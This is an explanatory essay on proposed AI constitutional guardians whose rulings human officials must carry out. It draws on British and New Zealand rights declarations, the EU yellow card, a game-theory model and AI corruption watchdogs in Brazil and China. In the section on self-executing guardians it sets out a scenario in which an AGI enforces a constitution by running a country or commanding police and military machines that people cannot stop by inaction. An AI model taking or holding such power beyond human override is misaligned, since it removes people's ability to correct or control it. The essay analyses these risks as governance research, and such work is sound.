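# AI constitutional guardians whose rulings human officials must carry out

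## What an AI constitutional guardian is and why someone must carry out its rulings

An AI constitutional guardian is a proposed AI system that would judge whether acts of government comply with the constitution. In some designs it cannot enforce its rulings, so a decree it finds unlawful stays in force, and continues to be funded, until human officials act on the ruling. This arrangement is attractive because it leaves people some control over the outcome, but many of those officials work for the government that the ruling goes against. No state is known to have such an institution, so the evidence has to come from human institutions with similar powers, trials of AI watchdogs, and experiments with AI reviewers.

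Constitutional review is the examination of a law or official act for conflict with the constitution. It long predates AI, and in most democracies judges do it. In the United States, any court may refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the Constitution, while Germany and many other countries leave that decision to a special constitutional court. Some of the work is simple, such as checking whether a president's term has expired. Much of it is harder because the court must weigh one constitutional principle against another, as when it decides whether a curfew restricts movement more than an epidemic warrants.

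*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Constitutional Adjudication*, which compares Estonia, the United States and several Arab states, opposes AI judges mainly because of that weighing. It would let AI search precedents and organise files but leave interpretation to human judges alone. Anyone who proposes an AI guardian has to reject that conclusion at least in part. Having humans carry out the rulings partly answers the objection, because the AI would interpret the constitution but could not act on its interpretation.

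### Judging, ordering and executing

Striking down a law usually takes three separate acts. Judging ends in a finding, for instance that a decree conflicts with a certain article. Ordering turns the finding into an instruction to somebody. Execution gives the ruling practical effect, for instance by publishing it, stopping a payment or refusing an order. Courts judge and usually also order, but they execute very little. They command no police force and control no budget except their own, and Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that they depend on the executive's aid to make their judgments effective.

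An executing official is a human who must act before a ruling takes effect. The role is given to a person because a person can decline. Some proposals call this official a "human actuator", though that makes the person sound like a machine part.

An invented case will serve as the running example. A president near the end of a term cites an emergency and issues a decree postponing the next election by twelve months. The guardian finds that the decree breaches the term limit, because the president would stay in office a year longer than the constitution allows. The governing party holds 170 of the legislature's 300 seats, 19 more than it needs to pass ordinary laws. For the election to go ahead on the original date, the electoral commission has to print ballots and open the polls, the treasury has to release the money, and the police have to protect the polling stations and refuse any order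 to close them.

The guardian's finding does none of this by itself. The morning after the ruling, the commission still has no ballots, and a police commander has two contradictory documents. The finding also requires judgment, because although counting the twelve months is easy, somebody must decide how far the emergency power reaches, and the president will say that it covers this case.

### Executive aggrandizement

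Countries already have courts, so the case for a new kind of reviewer has to start with what happens to those courts. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) described a pattern she called executive aggrandizement, in which elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, through institutional changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge them. The process is slow and, unlike a coup, leaves the same people in power. For Bermeo, its defining feature is that every change takes a legal form, whether a vote approves it or an elected leader lawfully decrees it, so those responsible can claim a democratic mandate.

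The older method was the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once. Bermeo counts five of these in the 1990s, from Peru to Haiti, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Aggrandizement is now more common, and courts are among its targets. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

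This record of human institutions is probably the best argument for a reviewer whose seats a president cannot fill. An AI guardian has no seats, but somebody still chooses its developers and operators, so the risk of capture shifts to that choice.

A guardian that compares official acts with the constitution has little to object to when the constitution itself is lawfully changed. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa's party won 73 percent of the legislature's seats in 2013, the constitution allowed amendment by a two-thirds vote, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. Provided that the vote followed the amendment procedure, a guardian would have had little basis for objecting. The invented president's party has 170 of 300 seats, 30 short of what a rule like Ecuador's would require, which is one reason to use a decree. The decree still fits Bermeo's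 definition, since a freely elected official issues it in legal form, though a twelve-month delay is bolder than most of the moves she describes.

### The guardian that needs no officials

A guardian's rulings could instead be self-executing, meaning that machines carry them out without any human act. In the running example, software at the treasury would release the election money, automated systems would prepare the polls, and police robots would ignore the president's order to close them, so no human commander would have to choose between that order and the guardian's ruling.

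Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the fullest argument that an institution of this kind could work and last in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, an institution could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The philosopher William MacAskill applied the argument to a constitution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He supposes that a single dominant power wants to fix some constitution in place, and lists four things it would do. The details below come mostly from *AGI and Lock-in*.

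1. Align an AGI with the constitution, so that it understands the text and has enforcement as its goal. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the institution needs only an easier version of the task. Human-level AI would be enough, and a power without rivals could afford slow and expensive checks that a company in a race would skip.

2. Give the AGI the means of enforcement. It could run the country outright. Alternatively, the builders could design every military and police machine to obey the constitution, to stop others from building machines that do not, and to consult the AGI in cases of doubt.

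3. Store copies in many places. If damage strikes the copies independently, the chance that it alters a majority of them falls exponentially as their number grows. Repetition protects calculation too. A computation of *w* steps needs something on the order of *w* log *w* steps once the machine repeats each part and takes the commonest answer, and that is affordable even when *w* is enormous. Distance between the copies takes care of fires and earthquakes.

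4. Reload the original AGI to check its successors. An AI that works in the world has to keep learning, and learning might shift its values. A fresh copy has had no chance to drift. For a hard case the institution could start many fresh copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and compare the verdicts. If the verdict changes with the order, something is wrong with the judging. MacAskill likens the procedure to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

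Storage and fresh copies would be useful to any AI guardian. The means of enforcement are what a design with human execution leaves out, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why so much hangs on them. Many states have fallen because soldiers or security forces launched a coup, or stood by while others did. A regime whose essential work is in the hands of loyal AI systems no longer runs that risk. People outside it could not seriously harm it by inaction, and would have to attack it. Human execution keeps inaction available as a way to stop a guardian. (It stops an executive too, unless the executive has automated its own staff.)

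This argument is based on computing theory and history, and no experiment has tested it. The three authors claim that such an institution is feasible, but leave open how likely anyone is to build one. They are confident about the parts on storing information and resisting outside disruption, but less sure that AI systems would take on the right goals and keep them. Their claims about the longest time spans also assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic power, although MacAskill adds that a single country could do the same within its own borders.

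A permanent institution also need not be tyrannical. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting. They think it might even be good to make some institutions stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. A self-executing guardian of free elections would be such an institution, and its defenders could fairly say that it would protect voters from the president in the running example better than any police commander would.

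### Perfect enforcement

In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the law professor Noam Kolt gives reasons to worry about such a system even if it works as planned. Human authorities have limited time and attention, so they detect only some breaches of the law and punish fewer. AI agents that work at superhuman speed and scale could find and penalise even the most minor breaches. Kolt calls this "perfect enforcement" and thinks it would probably change people's relationship with law for the worse. It could end civil disobedience, which has been one way to resist unjust laws. It could also obstruct legal reform, because people trying to challenge a law might face sanctions before they could bring their case to court. And it would give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the agents, whether a company with business interests or a government that wants to silence dissent.

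Kolt mainly discusses laws that bind the public, whereas a constitutional guardian's rulings bind the government. Catching every unlawful decree is much less alarming than catching every unlawful remark online. But the point about reform still applies, because constitutional law often changes when a government keeps doing something that the current interpretation forbids. In 1923 the US Supreme Court struck down a minimum-wage law for women in the District of Columbia. Washington State kept a similar law, a hotel worker sued for the wages she was owed under it, and in 1937 the Court upheld the law and reversed its earlier position. A machine that disabled every such law in 1923 would have prevented the case that led the Court to correct its mistake.

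The worry about control applies even more strongly to a self-executing guardian. It commands the treasury's software and the police robots, so a person who gained control of it would not need to win an election or persuade a single general. Control of a guardian that can only issue findings would give that person much less power. Kolt also expects a few underlying models to power most legal AI, so one model's peculiarities would affect many decisions at once. If that holds for a guardian, it may well repeat the same error across many rulings.

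### Who has discussed the design

Few writings address an AI reviewer that has real authority but cannot enforce its rulings. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the reverse problem of how courts should review decisions that governments make with AI. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Constitutional Adjudication* calls its subject "comparatively underexplored" and considers AI only as an assistant to judges. The closest proposal may be a scheme by Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, in which an AI system could produce a cryptographic proof that an order breaks the system's registered commitments. The proof would force a special bureau to review the order, but Assis insists that this is "not a vote or a veto". Unlike a guardian, which would apply a country's constitution, the AI system in this scheme would apply its own commitments.

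The wider question of ceding decisions to AI has had far more attention. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governing bodies. He said people share this expectation because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

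A month later the matter became a public quarrel. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and complained that the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car. Axios, which had published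 the report, stood by it. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

An AI guardian falls on both sides of Amodei's line. Checking a decree against a constitution is a bounded task, like designing a drug, but the result determines what a government may do. Having human officials carry out the rulings is meant to give the AI the task and leave governing to people, which works only if the officials' part is more than a formality.

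### The design question

Suppose a war has begun and the guardian in the running example has misread the clause of the constitution that permits a delay in wartime. If its ruling takes effect automatically, the polls open under bombardment and nobody can postpone them. If the electoral commission, the treasury and the police must carry out the ruling, any of them can hold back while people reread the clause.

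Suppose the guardian is right and there is no real emergency. The same freedom to hold back then helps the president, who needs only twelve months and can pressure the treasury, promise the police commander a promotion, and wait.

A designer can change how hard it is for officials to refuse a ruling and how long a refusal can last, starting with whether the law requires them to act. The designer can't just tell officials to carry out correct rulings and refuse mistaken ones, because they may not know on the day whether a ruling is correct, and the president will be telling them it is a mistake.

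## Choosing how much legal force a ruling has

The force that the constitution gives the guardian's ruling determines whether the police commander in the running example must legally follow the ruling or the president's decree. The table lists five possibilities, from weakest to strongest, and applies each to the decree that postpones the election. Under all five, the ruling takes effect only if officials carry it out.

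| Form of ruling | What the guardian issues | Who must act next | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | A view that the decree conflicts with the term limit | Nobody | The decree stays in force |
| Declaratory ruling | A formal finding that the decree breaks the constitution | Nobody, though the legislature may choose to repeal the decree | The decree stays in force, with a public finding against it |
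| Duty to respond | The same formal finding, sent to the government | A minister must answer in the legislature by a deadline | The minister breaks a legal duty, but the decree stays in force |
| Temporary suspension | An order that blocks the decree for a fixed time | Officials must stop applying the decree while the legislature decides what to do | The block runs out and the decree revives |
| Annulment | An order that cancels the decree | The electoral commission, treasury and police must prepare for the original date | The decree has no legal force, but no election takes place either |

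If the guardian only issues an advisory opinion or a declaratory ruling, or imposes a duty to respond, the decree remains valid law. A commander who refuses to close the polling stations is disobeying a lawful order, and the president can dismiss the commander for it. If the guardian suspends or annuls the decree, closing the polling stations becomes unlawful, and a later court could punish it. The guardian can't force the commander to act in either case, but a suspension or annulment shifts the legal risk from refusing the order to carrying it out.

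Even an annulment does not have to be final. Canada's notwithstanding clause, for example, lets a legislature keep in force certain laws that conflict with protected rights.

Annulment can also work with no physical force behind it. In 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks shortly before the UK was due to leave the European Union. On 24 September the Supreme Court unanimously held that the suspension was unlawful and had no effect. The Speaker of the House of Commons announced that the House would sit the next day, and it did. Johnson said he disagreed with the judges but would respect their decision. This is probably the closest British parallel to the running example, since the head of a government tried to stop an elected body from meeting. The annulment worked because the Speaker acted at once and the prime minister complied.

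### Declarations of incompatibility in the United Kingdom

British courts can cancel a minister's unlawful decision, but they can't cancel an Act of Parliament for breaching human rights. A court must try to interpret the Act consistently with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. If it can't, the High Court or a higher court may notify Parliament of the conflict by issuing a declaration of incompatibility under section 4 of the Human Rights Act 1998. The conflicting Act stays in force, and the declaration isn't binding, even on the parties to the case. The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) confirms that neither the government nor Parliament has a legal duty to fix the conflict.

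In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, declared that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial was incompatible with the Convention. The declaration did not free the detainees, but Parliament replaced the detention power the following March with control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet.

The Ministry of Justice lists 63 declarations between October 2000, when section 4 came into force, and the end of July 2025:

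- Higher courts overturned 13 on appeal.
- In 5 cases Parliament had already changed the law before the court ruled.
- The authorities dealt with 28 afterwards. They used remedial orders, a fast procedure by which a minister can amend an Act, for 11 of these, other legislation for 16, and a mix of measures for one.
- The remaining 17 were unresolved. Four were open to appeal, the government had proposed remedial orders for six, and it was still considering seven.

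Of the 41 declarations that needed a response, 28 had received one. This count leaves out declarations that courts overturned, those still open to appeal and those made after the law had changed. That is a good record for rulings that nobody has to obey. But the ministry has no category for refusal, so a declaration that the government never acts on would stay listed as under consideration. One from May 2021 was still listed that way more than four years later. Another, made in February 2015 in a case brought by embassy workers, didn't get its remedial order until 2023.

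The case that ended in a mix of measures concerned the ban on voting by prisoners, which a Scottish court declared incompatible in January 2007. Ministers took about a decade to let a small number of prisoners on temporary release vote. Scotland later gave the vote to prisoners serving short sentences, but only for its own elections. The ban remains in the statute for elections to the UK Parliament, although the official count lists the declaration as fully addressed.

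How much force a designer should give rulings depends partly on how often they are overturned. Higher courts overturned 13 of the declarations, about a fifth of the total. In February 2024, for instance, the High Court ruled against a law that stopped some people who had committed murder as children from asking for a shorter minimum term. Thirteen months later, the Court of Appeal found the law compatible. The declaration had left the law in force, so the mistake did little damage. An annulment would have taken the law out of force for those thirteen months, unless the court had delayed its effect until the appeal.

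Someone who wins only a declaration in a British court can still go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and the UK has a treaty obligation to carry out that court's judgments against it. Ministers who ignore a declaration may therefore face a binding judgment on the same point later. An AI guardian that could only issue declarations would have no such court to back it up unless its designer provided one.

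A dispute over Northern Ireland involved both a declaration and a stronger ruling. A 2023 Act offered people who cooperated with a new commission immunity from prosecution for crimes committed during the Troubles, the conflict that ended in 1998. In February 2024 a judge declared the immunity incompatible with the Convention and also disapplied it, which ended its legal effect. The power to disapply came from the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Martina Dillon, John McEvoy* (2026), the justices unanimously reversed the disapplication because the Act did not breach that agreement. The declarations against the immunity survived because the government had dropped its appeal against them. Bereaved families therefore kept their formal finding, but it was up to ministers and Parliament to remove the immunity.

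The government dropped that appeal after the 2024 general election brought in a new Secretary of State. In an ordinary democracy, much of a declaration's value is that it stays on the record until a more sympathetic government can act on it. But the president in the running example is postponing the election that could bring in such a government.

### New Zealand's duty to respond

New Zealand has tried all three of the weaker forms of ruling. The Attorney-General, a member of the government, must tell Parliament when a bill appears to breach the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act. This report is advisory, and Parliament can pass the bill anyway. The courts developed the declaratory ruling themselves. In 2015, in a case brought by five prisoners, the High Court declared that a ban on voting by all sentenced prisoners was inconsistent with the Act. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld, by three votes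 to two, the power to make such declarations.

In 2022, New Zealand's Parliament added a duty to respond to declarations of inconsistency. The original bill would have created "only a mechanical requirement" for the Attorney-General to report a declaration, according to the committee report on Parliament's *New Zealand Bill of Rights (Declarations of Inconsistency) Amendment Bill*. The committee wanted the government to respond as well. Under the final law, the Attorney-General must notify the House within six sitting days of a declaration becoming final, according to Scoop's *New Zealand Bill Of Rights (Declarations Of Inconsistency) Amendment Bill Passes Third*. The responsible minister must present a response within six months of that notice. Meanwhile, a parliamentary committee studies the declaration and reports within four months. The House then debates the declaration, the committee's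 report and the government's response.

Parliament deliberately put only part of this into the statute. RNZ's *When courts tell parliament 'no', what next?* (2022) reported that the committee left the parliamentary steps to the House's own rules because the House has the exclusive right to run its own business. Another committee of the House can change the four-month deadline. A guardian's designer would also have to choose which steps to put in statute and which to leave to parliament's rules. A governing party with 170 of 300 seats could probably rewrite such rules whenever it wanted more time.

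The six-month deadline would help the president, who wants to delay the election by twelve months. Half of that delay could pass before a minister had to explain anything. If the original election date was less than six months away when the guardian ruled, that date would pass before the deadline.

The duty requires the government to respond, but the government can refuse to change the law. In November 2022 New Zealand's Supreme Court declared that the voting age of 18 unjustifiably discriminated against 16- and 17-year-olds. The government responded sympathetically, noting that the three-year election cycle leaves some people almost 21 before they can first vote for Parliament. Ministers then introduced a bill to lower the voting age for local elections only, but a new government stopped work on it after the 2023 election.

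The prisoners' declaration had a more discouraging outcome. The Spinoff's *Prisoner voting roll back prompts outcry from legal experts* recounts that Parliament responded in 2020 by restoring the vote to people serving less than three years. Five years later, a different government decided to remove it again. Victoria University of Wellington's *Why imposing voting ban on prisoners is flawed* says that the government's own Attorney-General, Judith Collins, reported that the new ban was inconsistent with the Bill of Rights. Parliament passed it anyway, and it took effect on 20 December 2025 for people who offend after that date. A commentary on NZCity argued that the reversal would damage a "critical but fragile check on government power". Even in a stable democracy like New Zealand, Parliament overrode a court's finding and an official warning about who may vote.

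*B v The Attorney-General* (2026) concerned whether a court should issue a declaration that it expects the government to ignore. A 19-year-old had been convicted under a 2024 law against showing gang insignia in public because his cap displayed a relative's name in a gang's lettering and colours. The Attorney-General conceded that the law limited free expression without justification, but argued that a declaration would be useless because Parliament had already seen an official report on the problem and passed the law anyway. The judge, Gwyn, rejected this argument and made the declaration. The conviction stood, and the police can go on enforcing the law until Parliament changes it.

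Gwyn reasoned that expecting political resistance should not make judges hold back, since they would then be deciding cases on political guesses that nobody outside the court could check. The judgment attributes the opposing argument to the legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh, who holds that judges may need to show restraint to preserve their courts' reputation and because the other branches may not accept a ruling from people nobody elected. New Zealand's then Attorney-General, David Parker, similarly warned in a speech that if courts found breaches everywhere, Parliament would put their declarations "in the dustbin very easily" (Kohere, 2022, *Attorney-General David Parker talks tough on the separation of powers*).

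A legislature can also prevent a court from ruling at all. In 2026 New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that a clause in a land settlement Act barred the High Court from hearing a request for a declaration, as TheLawyerMag's *Court of Appeal upholds Treaty settlement ouster clause barring rights challenge* reported. If an ordinary law could restrict the guardian's jurisdiction like this, the president's 170 votes would be enough to stop it from ruling. The guardian's right to issue findings therefore needs constitutional protection even if those findings have no legal force.

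### The EU's yellow card

The European Union has a duty to respond that begins only when enough reviewers agree. Since 2009, national parliaments have had eight weeks to object that a draft EU law breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each country's parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers. If the objections reach one third of all votes, or a quarter for drafts on police and criminal justice, the draft receives a "yellow card". The European Commission, which writes most draft EU laws, must then review it. The Commission can keep, change or withdraw the draft, and must give reasons.

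The first yellow card went to a draft nicknamed Monti II, which the Commission proposed in March 2012. It dealt with conflicts between the right to strike and companies' freedom to do business across borders. By May, twelve parliaments or chambers had objected with 19 of the 54 votes, one more than the threshold. The Commission withdrew the draft in September.

The Commission denied that the draft breached subsidiarity and said it was withdrawing Monti II because the proposal was unlikely to get enough support from the European Parliament and the Council, where governments vote. This explanation is plausible, because the draft needed every government's agreement and trade unions had campaigned against it. Supporters of national parliaments could still call the withdrawal a victory for the yellow card, and the two explanations are hard to separate, because objections from twelve parliaments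 and chambers were a sign that at least one government might vote no.

Later cases suggest that the yellow card has little force of its own. The Commission received two more, in 2013 over a European public prosecutor and in 2016 over the pay of workers sent abroad by their employers. It kept both drafts, and both eventually became law, although only some member states joined the prosecutor scheme.

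A designer could still borrow the threshold by requiring the government to respond only when several AI systems from different developers independently found a breach. The government would then have to respond to fewer findings that were one system's error. The timing is harder to copy. National parliaments have eight weeks to object before a draft becomes law, so the draft can do no harm during the review, but the president's decree would already be in effect.

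### How a ruling without force can still work

A police commander who is the only official to refuse the president's order will probably lose the job. If the treasury and the electoral commission also refuse, the president may have nobody left to carry out the postponement. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this kind of problem in a 1997 article, *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*. In his model, a ruler can survive the opposition of one group of citizens but not of two together, so limits on power last only if the groups agree on what counts as a breach and expect each other to resist it.

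In a simplified version, two groups each lose 3 if the president's breach stands. Challenging it costs a group 1, whether or not the challenge works, and it works only if both groups join in. One group's results are:

| | The other group challenges | The other group stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **It challenges** | −1 | −4 |
| **It stays quiet** | −3 | −3 |

A group that challenges alone pays the cost of 1 and still suffers the breach, which makes −4. Let *p* be the probability, in this group's opinion, that the other will challenge. Its expected result from challenging is

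−1 × *p* − 4 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 4.

Staying quiet always gives −3. Challenging is better when 3*p* − 4 is greater than −3, which means when *p* is greater than 1/3.

Two outcomes are stable, and they differ only in what the groups expect of each other, since each group's interests are the same in both. If each group expects the other to challenge the breach, both do and it fails. If each expects the other to stay quiet, both stay quiet and the breach stands, although both would have been better off if both had resisted.

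A public ruling can help here. Suppose both groups privately think the decree is unlawful, but each gives the other only a one-in-four chance of resisting. Challenging then has an expected result of −3.25, slightly worse than staying quiet, so neither group challenges the decree. The guardian then publishes its finding. Each group knows that the other has seen it, and that the other knows they both have. If each raises its estimate to one half, the expected result of challenging becomes −2.5, and both challenge, even though the guardian has ordered nobody to do anything. A private letter to each group with the same legal analysis would probably have done much less, because neither would have known that the other had received one.

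Distrust weakens the effect. Suppose a group that trusts the guardian will challenge after a ruling, while a group that distrusts it still has only a one-in-four chance of doing so. If the other group trusts the guardian with probability *t*, it will challenge with probability *p* = *t* + (1 − *t*)/4. This exceeds one third when *t* is above 1/9, so a little trust is enough with these numbers. But *t* is one group's estimate of the other's trust. A group might trust the guardian completely and still not challenge because it thinks the other group regards the guardian as an opposition machine.

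Fear of reprisal raises the threshold for challenging much further. If the president also punishes a group that challenges alone, and this lowers its payoff by another 3, to −7, challenging is worthwhile only when *p* is above 2/3. The ruling that raised each group's estimate to one half is no longer enough, and *t* now has to exceed 5/9. Reprisals therefore make distrust far more damaging. A president who wants to defeat a ruling can increase both fear and distrust by prosecuting the first official who obeys it and spreading doubts about who controls the guardian.

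A ruling is also of little use if one group doesn't mind the breach. The president's supporters may welcome another twelve months in power. If their loss from the breach is less than 1, joining a challenge is never worth it, even if they are certain that others will join. This can happen in Weingast's model, where the ruler can harm one group and share the gains with the other. He thought that rival groups had to agree on the limits in advance, as the English parties did after the revolution of 1688, so that each would defend the other against a breach.

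The model shows that a declaration can work without legal force, but it is theoretical and its numbers are assumed. Real groups rarely know what the other side stands to lose.

### What carries over to an AI guardian

Most of the British and New Zealand evidence comes from governments that accept the rules even when they dislike a ruling. Complying has also required them to give up fairly little. The UK has had to change its laws on matters such as embassy workers' employment claims and benefits for unmarried parents whose partners had died, but no minister lost power by agreeing. To comply, the president in the running example would have to face an election. The UK's record of dealing with 28 out of 41 declarations is therefore very weak evidence of what that president would do.

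Greater legal force alone might not ensure that officials carry out rulings. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind every member state in the same way. At the end of 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice, the UK had 9 cases awaiting full implementation, Hungary had 198 and Türkiye had 440. These figures partly reflect how many violations each country commits, so they do not measure compliance directly. Still, binding judgments do not produce the same results everywhere. Türkiye is also one of the countries where Bermeo found an elected executive weakening the courts.

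An AI guardian could alert the public by publishing a finding within minutes of a decree, before officials had begun to carry it out and before anyone had been punished for refusing. But that speed could also lead it to publish too much. British courts have issued about two and a half declarations a year, few enough for each to attract attention. A system that read every regulation might find hundreds of breaches, many of them trivial, and people would soon ignore many of its findings. Few would then see a ruling on a postponed election as a signal to act.

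One answer is for the guardian to publish only serious findings, but the rule for selecting them would need to be fixed and public. If the guardian stayed silent whenever it expected the government to ignore it, people could not tell whether a decree was lawful or the president was too strong to challenge. Gwyn's objection to strategic judging is even stronger here, because the coordination game depends on both groups interpreting the signal the same way.

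Trust is harder to design. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, draws on Joseph Raz's idea that people can accept an authority without understanding its reasoning if they can judge its past performance. Rost argues that even this could be difficult if the AI is far more capable than humans. A less powerful guardian could build a good record on simple cases that anyone can check, such as whether a term of office has expired, but that record would be weak evidence that it has judged the reach of the president's emergency power correctly. The president could also produce a rival AI that finds the decree lawful. Citizens who couldn't assess either system would probably believe the one their party preferred.

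Rost also argues that identifiable human institutions must hold the power to override such an authority, and that they must be capable of using it. A declaratory ruling easily passes this test because any government can ignore it. Annulment passes only if a human body can tell when the guardian is wrong.

The case for declarations was strongest where courts were reviewing laws made by an elected parliament that voters could soon replace. A decree that postpones an election comes from the executive and takes away the voters' chance to correct it. Suspension or annulment seems the better choice for such decrees, because it gives the commander, the treasury and the commission a legal reason to refuse the president. But if the ruling is mistaken, officials who obey a valid decree would be breaking the law. About a fifth of British judges' declarations were overturned, and nobody yet knows the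 rate for an AI guardian.

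## What happened when AI watchdogs could report but not enforce

Several AI systems have checked officials' spending and contracts and reported suspicious ones to people who could act. The four cases below, from Brazil, China and Albania, all concern money and corruption rather than constitutional questions. They are far too few to show how often officials act on an AI system's findings.

AI watchdogs usually leave action to humans. *Bots against corruption* (Odilla, 2023) examined 31 such tools in Brazil and found none that made decisions without human supervision.

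### Rosie and the Brazilian Congress

In 2016 three friends in Brazil raised money from 1,286 donors to build Rosie, a program that looked for suspicious expense claims by members of the lower house of Congress. *Citizens and their bots that sniff corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024) describes their project, Operação Serenata de Amor. Each member could claim back up to about $15,000 a month for meals, fuel, flights and car hire. House staff checked some 20,000 receipts a month by hand.

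Rosie compared the receipts with public records on companies and with price and location data from services such as Google and Yelp, then estimated how unusual each claim was. The house doesn't let members claim for alcohol or for other people's meals, so a receipt listing beer or two full meals was easy to flag. Rosie didn't cover the Senate, whose written rules were less clear. A constitutional guardian couldn't avoid unclear rules, since the case against the president's decree in the running example depends on how far an emergency power reaches.

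*Empowering political participation through artificial intelligence* (Savaget, Chiarini and Evans, 2018) says that Rosie flagged more than 8,000 claims in about six months. The team reported 629 of them, involving 216 of the 513 members, to the authorities. Odilla and Veloso give a different count. They say the group spent five days in January 2017 checking flagged claims one by one, then sent the house 587 requests for information about 971 claims and received 62 answers.

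The requests overwhelmed the understaffed department that had to respond, and it began sending standard replies that told the group to ask the politicians directly. This may have been overload rather than obstruction, but the people who had to look into the claims worked for the institution whose members had made them.

The group then turned to two bodies outside the house, the prosecution service and the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending. It learned that a loss had to exceed 10,000 or 76,000 reais, depending on the case, to justify the cost of an official procedure. One member had claimed 727 reais, about $200, for 13 meals in one day, which was far below either threshold. That member had repaid the money in 2016, after the project caught the claim.

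The group had a rule against naming politicians before officials answered its requests, but one of the founders now broke it by setting up a Twitter account that posted Rosie's findings with the members' names. Some of the named members paid money back, but there is no published total of repayments linked to Rosie. Cuducos and Córdova (2019) wrote in *Rosie the Robot* that members' spending on meals had fallen by about ten percent since Rosie was introduced. They helped create the project and the figure comes from its own research, so it is weak evidence that Rosie caused the fall. Odilla cites a study by Freire and colleagues that found no effect from another Brazilian project, an app and Twitter bot that let citizens monitor school construction.

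Public attention also faded. Twitter's rules on automated accounts stopped Rosie from tagging politicians, and fewer people responded to its posts. The founders moved on to other projects, and in July 2021 donations covered only 62 percent of the 4,500 reais the project needed each month. Rosie stopped posting on 10 November 2022, and few followers noticed.

A similar group that relied more on human volunteers, Operação Política Supervisionada, had better results. By its own count, politicians repaid 6.22 million reais after its audits, and Odilla and Veloso report that courts sentenced some of them. An employee of the Federal Court of Accounts had warned the group's founder that the court was likely to shelve a single complaint, so the group submitted cases against 20 politicians together. The same employee helped the group get the cases onto national television. Its volunteers also looked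 for shell companies, which probably involved larger sums than meal claims.

### Zero Trust in China's counties

Zero Trust was a Chinese system that looked for corruption among local officials. Nearly all public information about it comes from Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (2019), a newspaper report that relies largely on unnamed researchers and officials.

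The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the system with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. It could search more than 150 protected government databases and map officials' links to relatives and friends. A jump in bank savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in a relative's name could raise suspicion. The system then estimated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if it exceeded a set threshold. Human investigators had to verify the alert and make the final decision, with little help from the system, which was poor at explaining its conclusions.

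Between 2012 and early 2019 Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials in misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The total number of alerts isn't public, so nobody outside the programme can say what share led to action.

The trial covered 30 relatively poor and remote counties and cities, about one percent of the country's administrative area. One researcher told Chen that these places were chosen to avoid large-scale resistance from powerful bureaucrats. The system met resistance anyway, and Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua had all switched it off. A party official in Ningxiang, one of the few places still using it, spoke of "enormous pressure".

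The obvious explanation, that officials didn't want to be caught, is plausible but unconfirmed. The local governments did not answer the newspaper's questions, and a researcher said only that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Some officials also objected that no law or regulation authorised a computer to search sensitive databases, which is a fair legal complaint whatever their motives.

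Public reporting on Zero Trust seems to end there, but China went on using AI against corruption. Yang (2026) reported in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that the central anti-graft authorities were stepping up their use of AI. StratNews Global's *Xi Pushes AI to Root Out Bidding Corruption* describes guidelines for public tenders under which AI systems flag suspicious documents and make recommendations to the officials in charge.

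The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes a case in Zhejiang province, where an anti-graft body detained Feng Jiang, a manager of state-owned assets, in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders. Investigators found that Feng had accepted hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. State television chose this case for a documentary about corrupt officials, so it doesn't show how often an alert leads to an arrest.

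China's leaders have a reason to support these newer systems, which help them watch their subordinates. Zero Trust depended on the local governments whose staff it checked, and they could switch it off. A constitutional guardian would have to check the head of the government, who has no superior with an interest in keeping it on.

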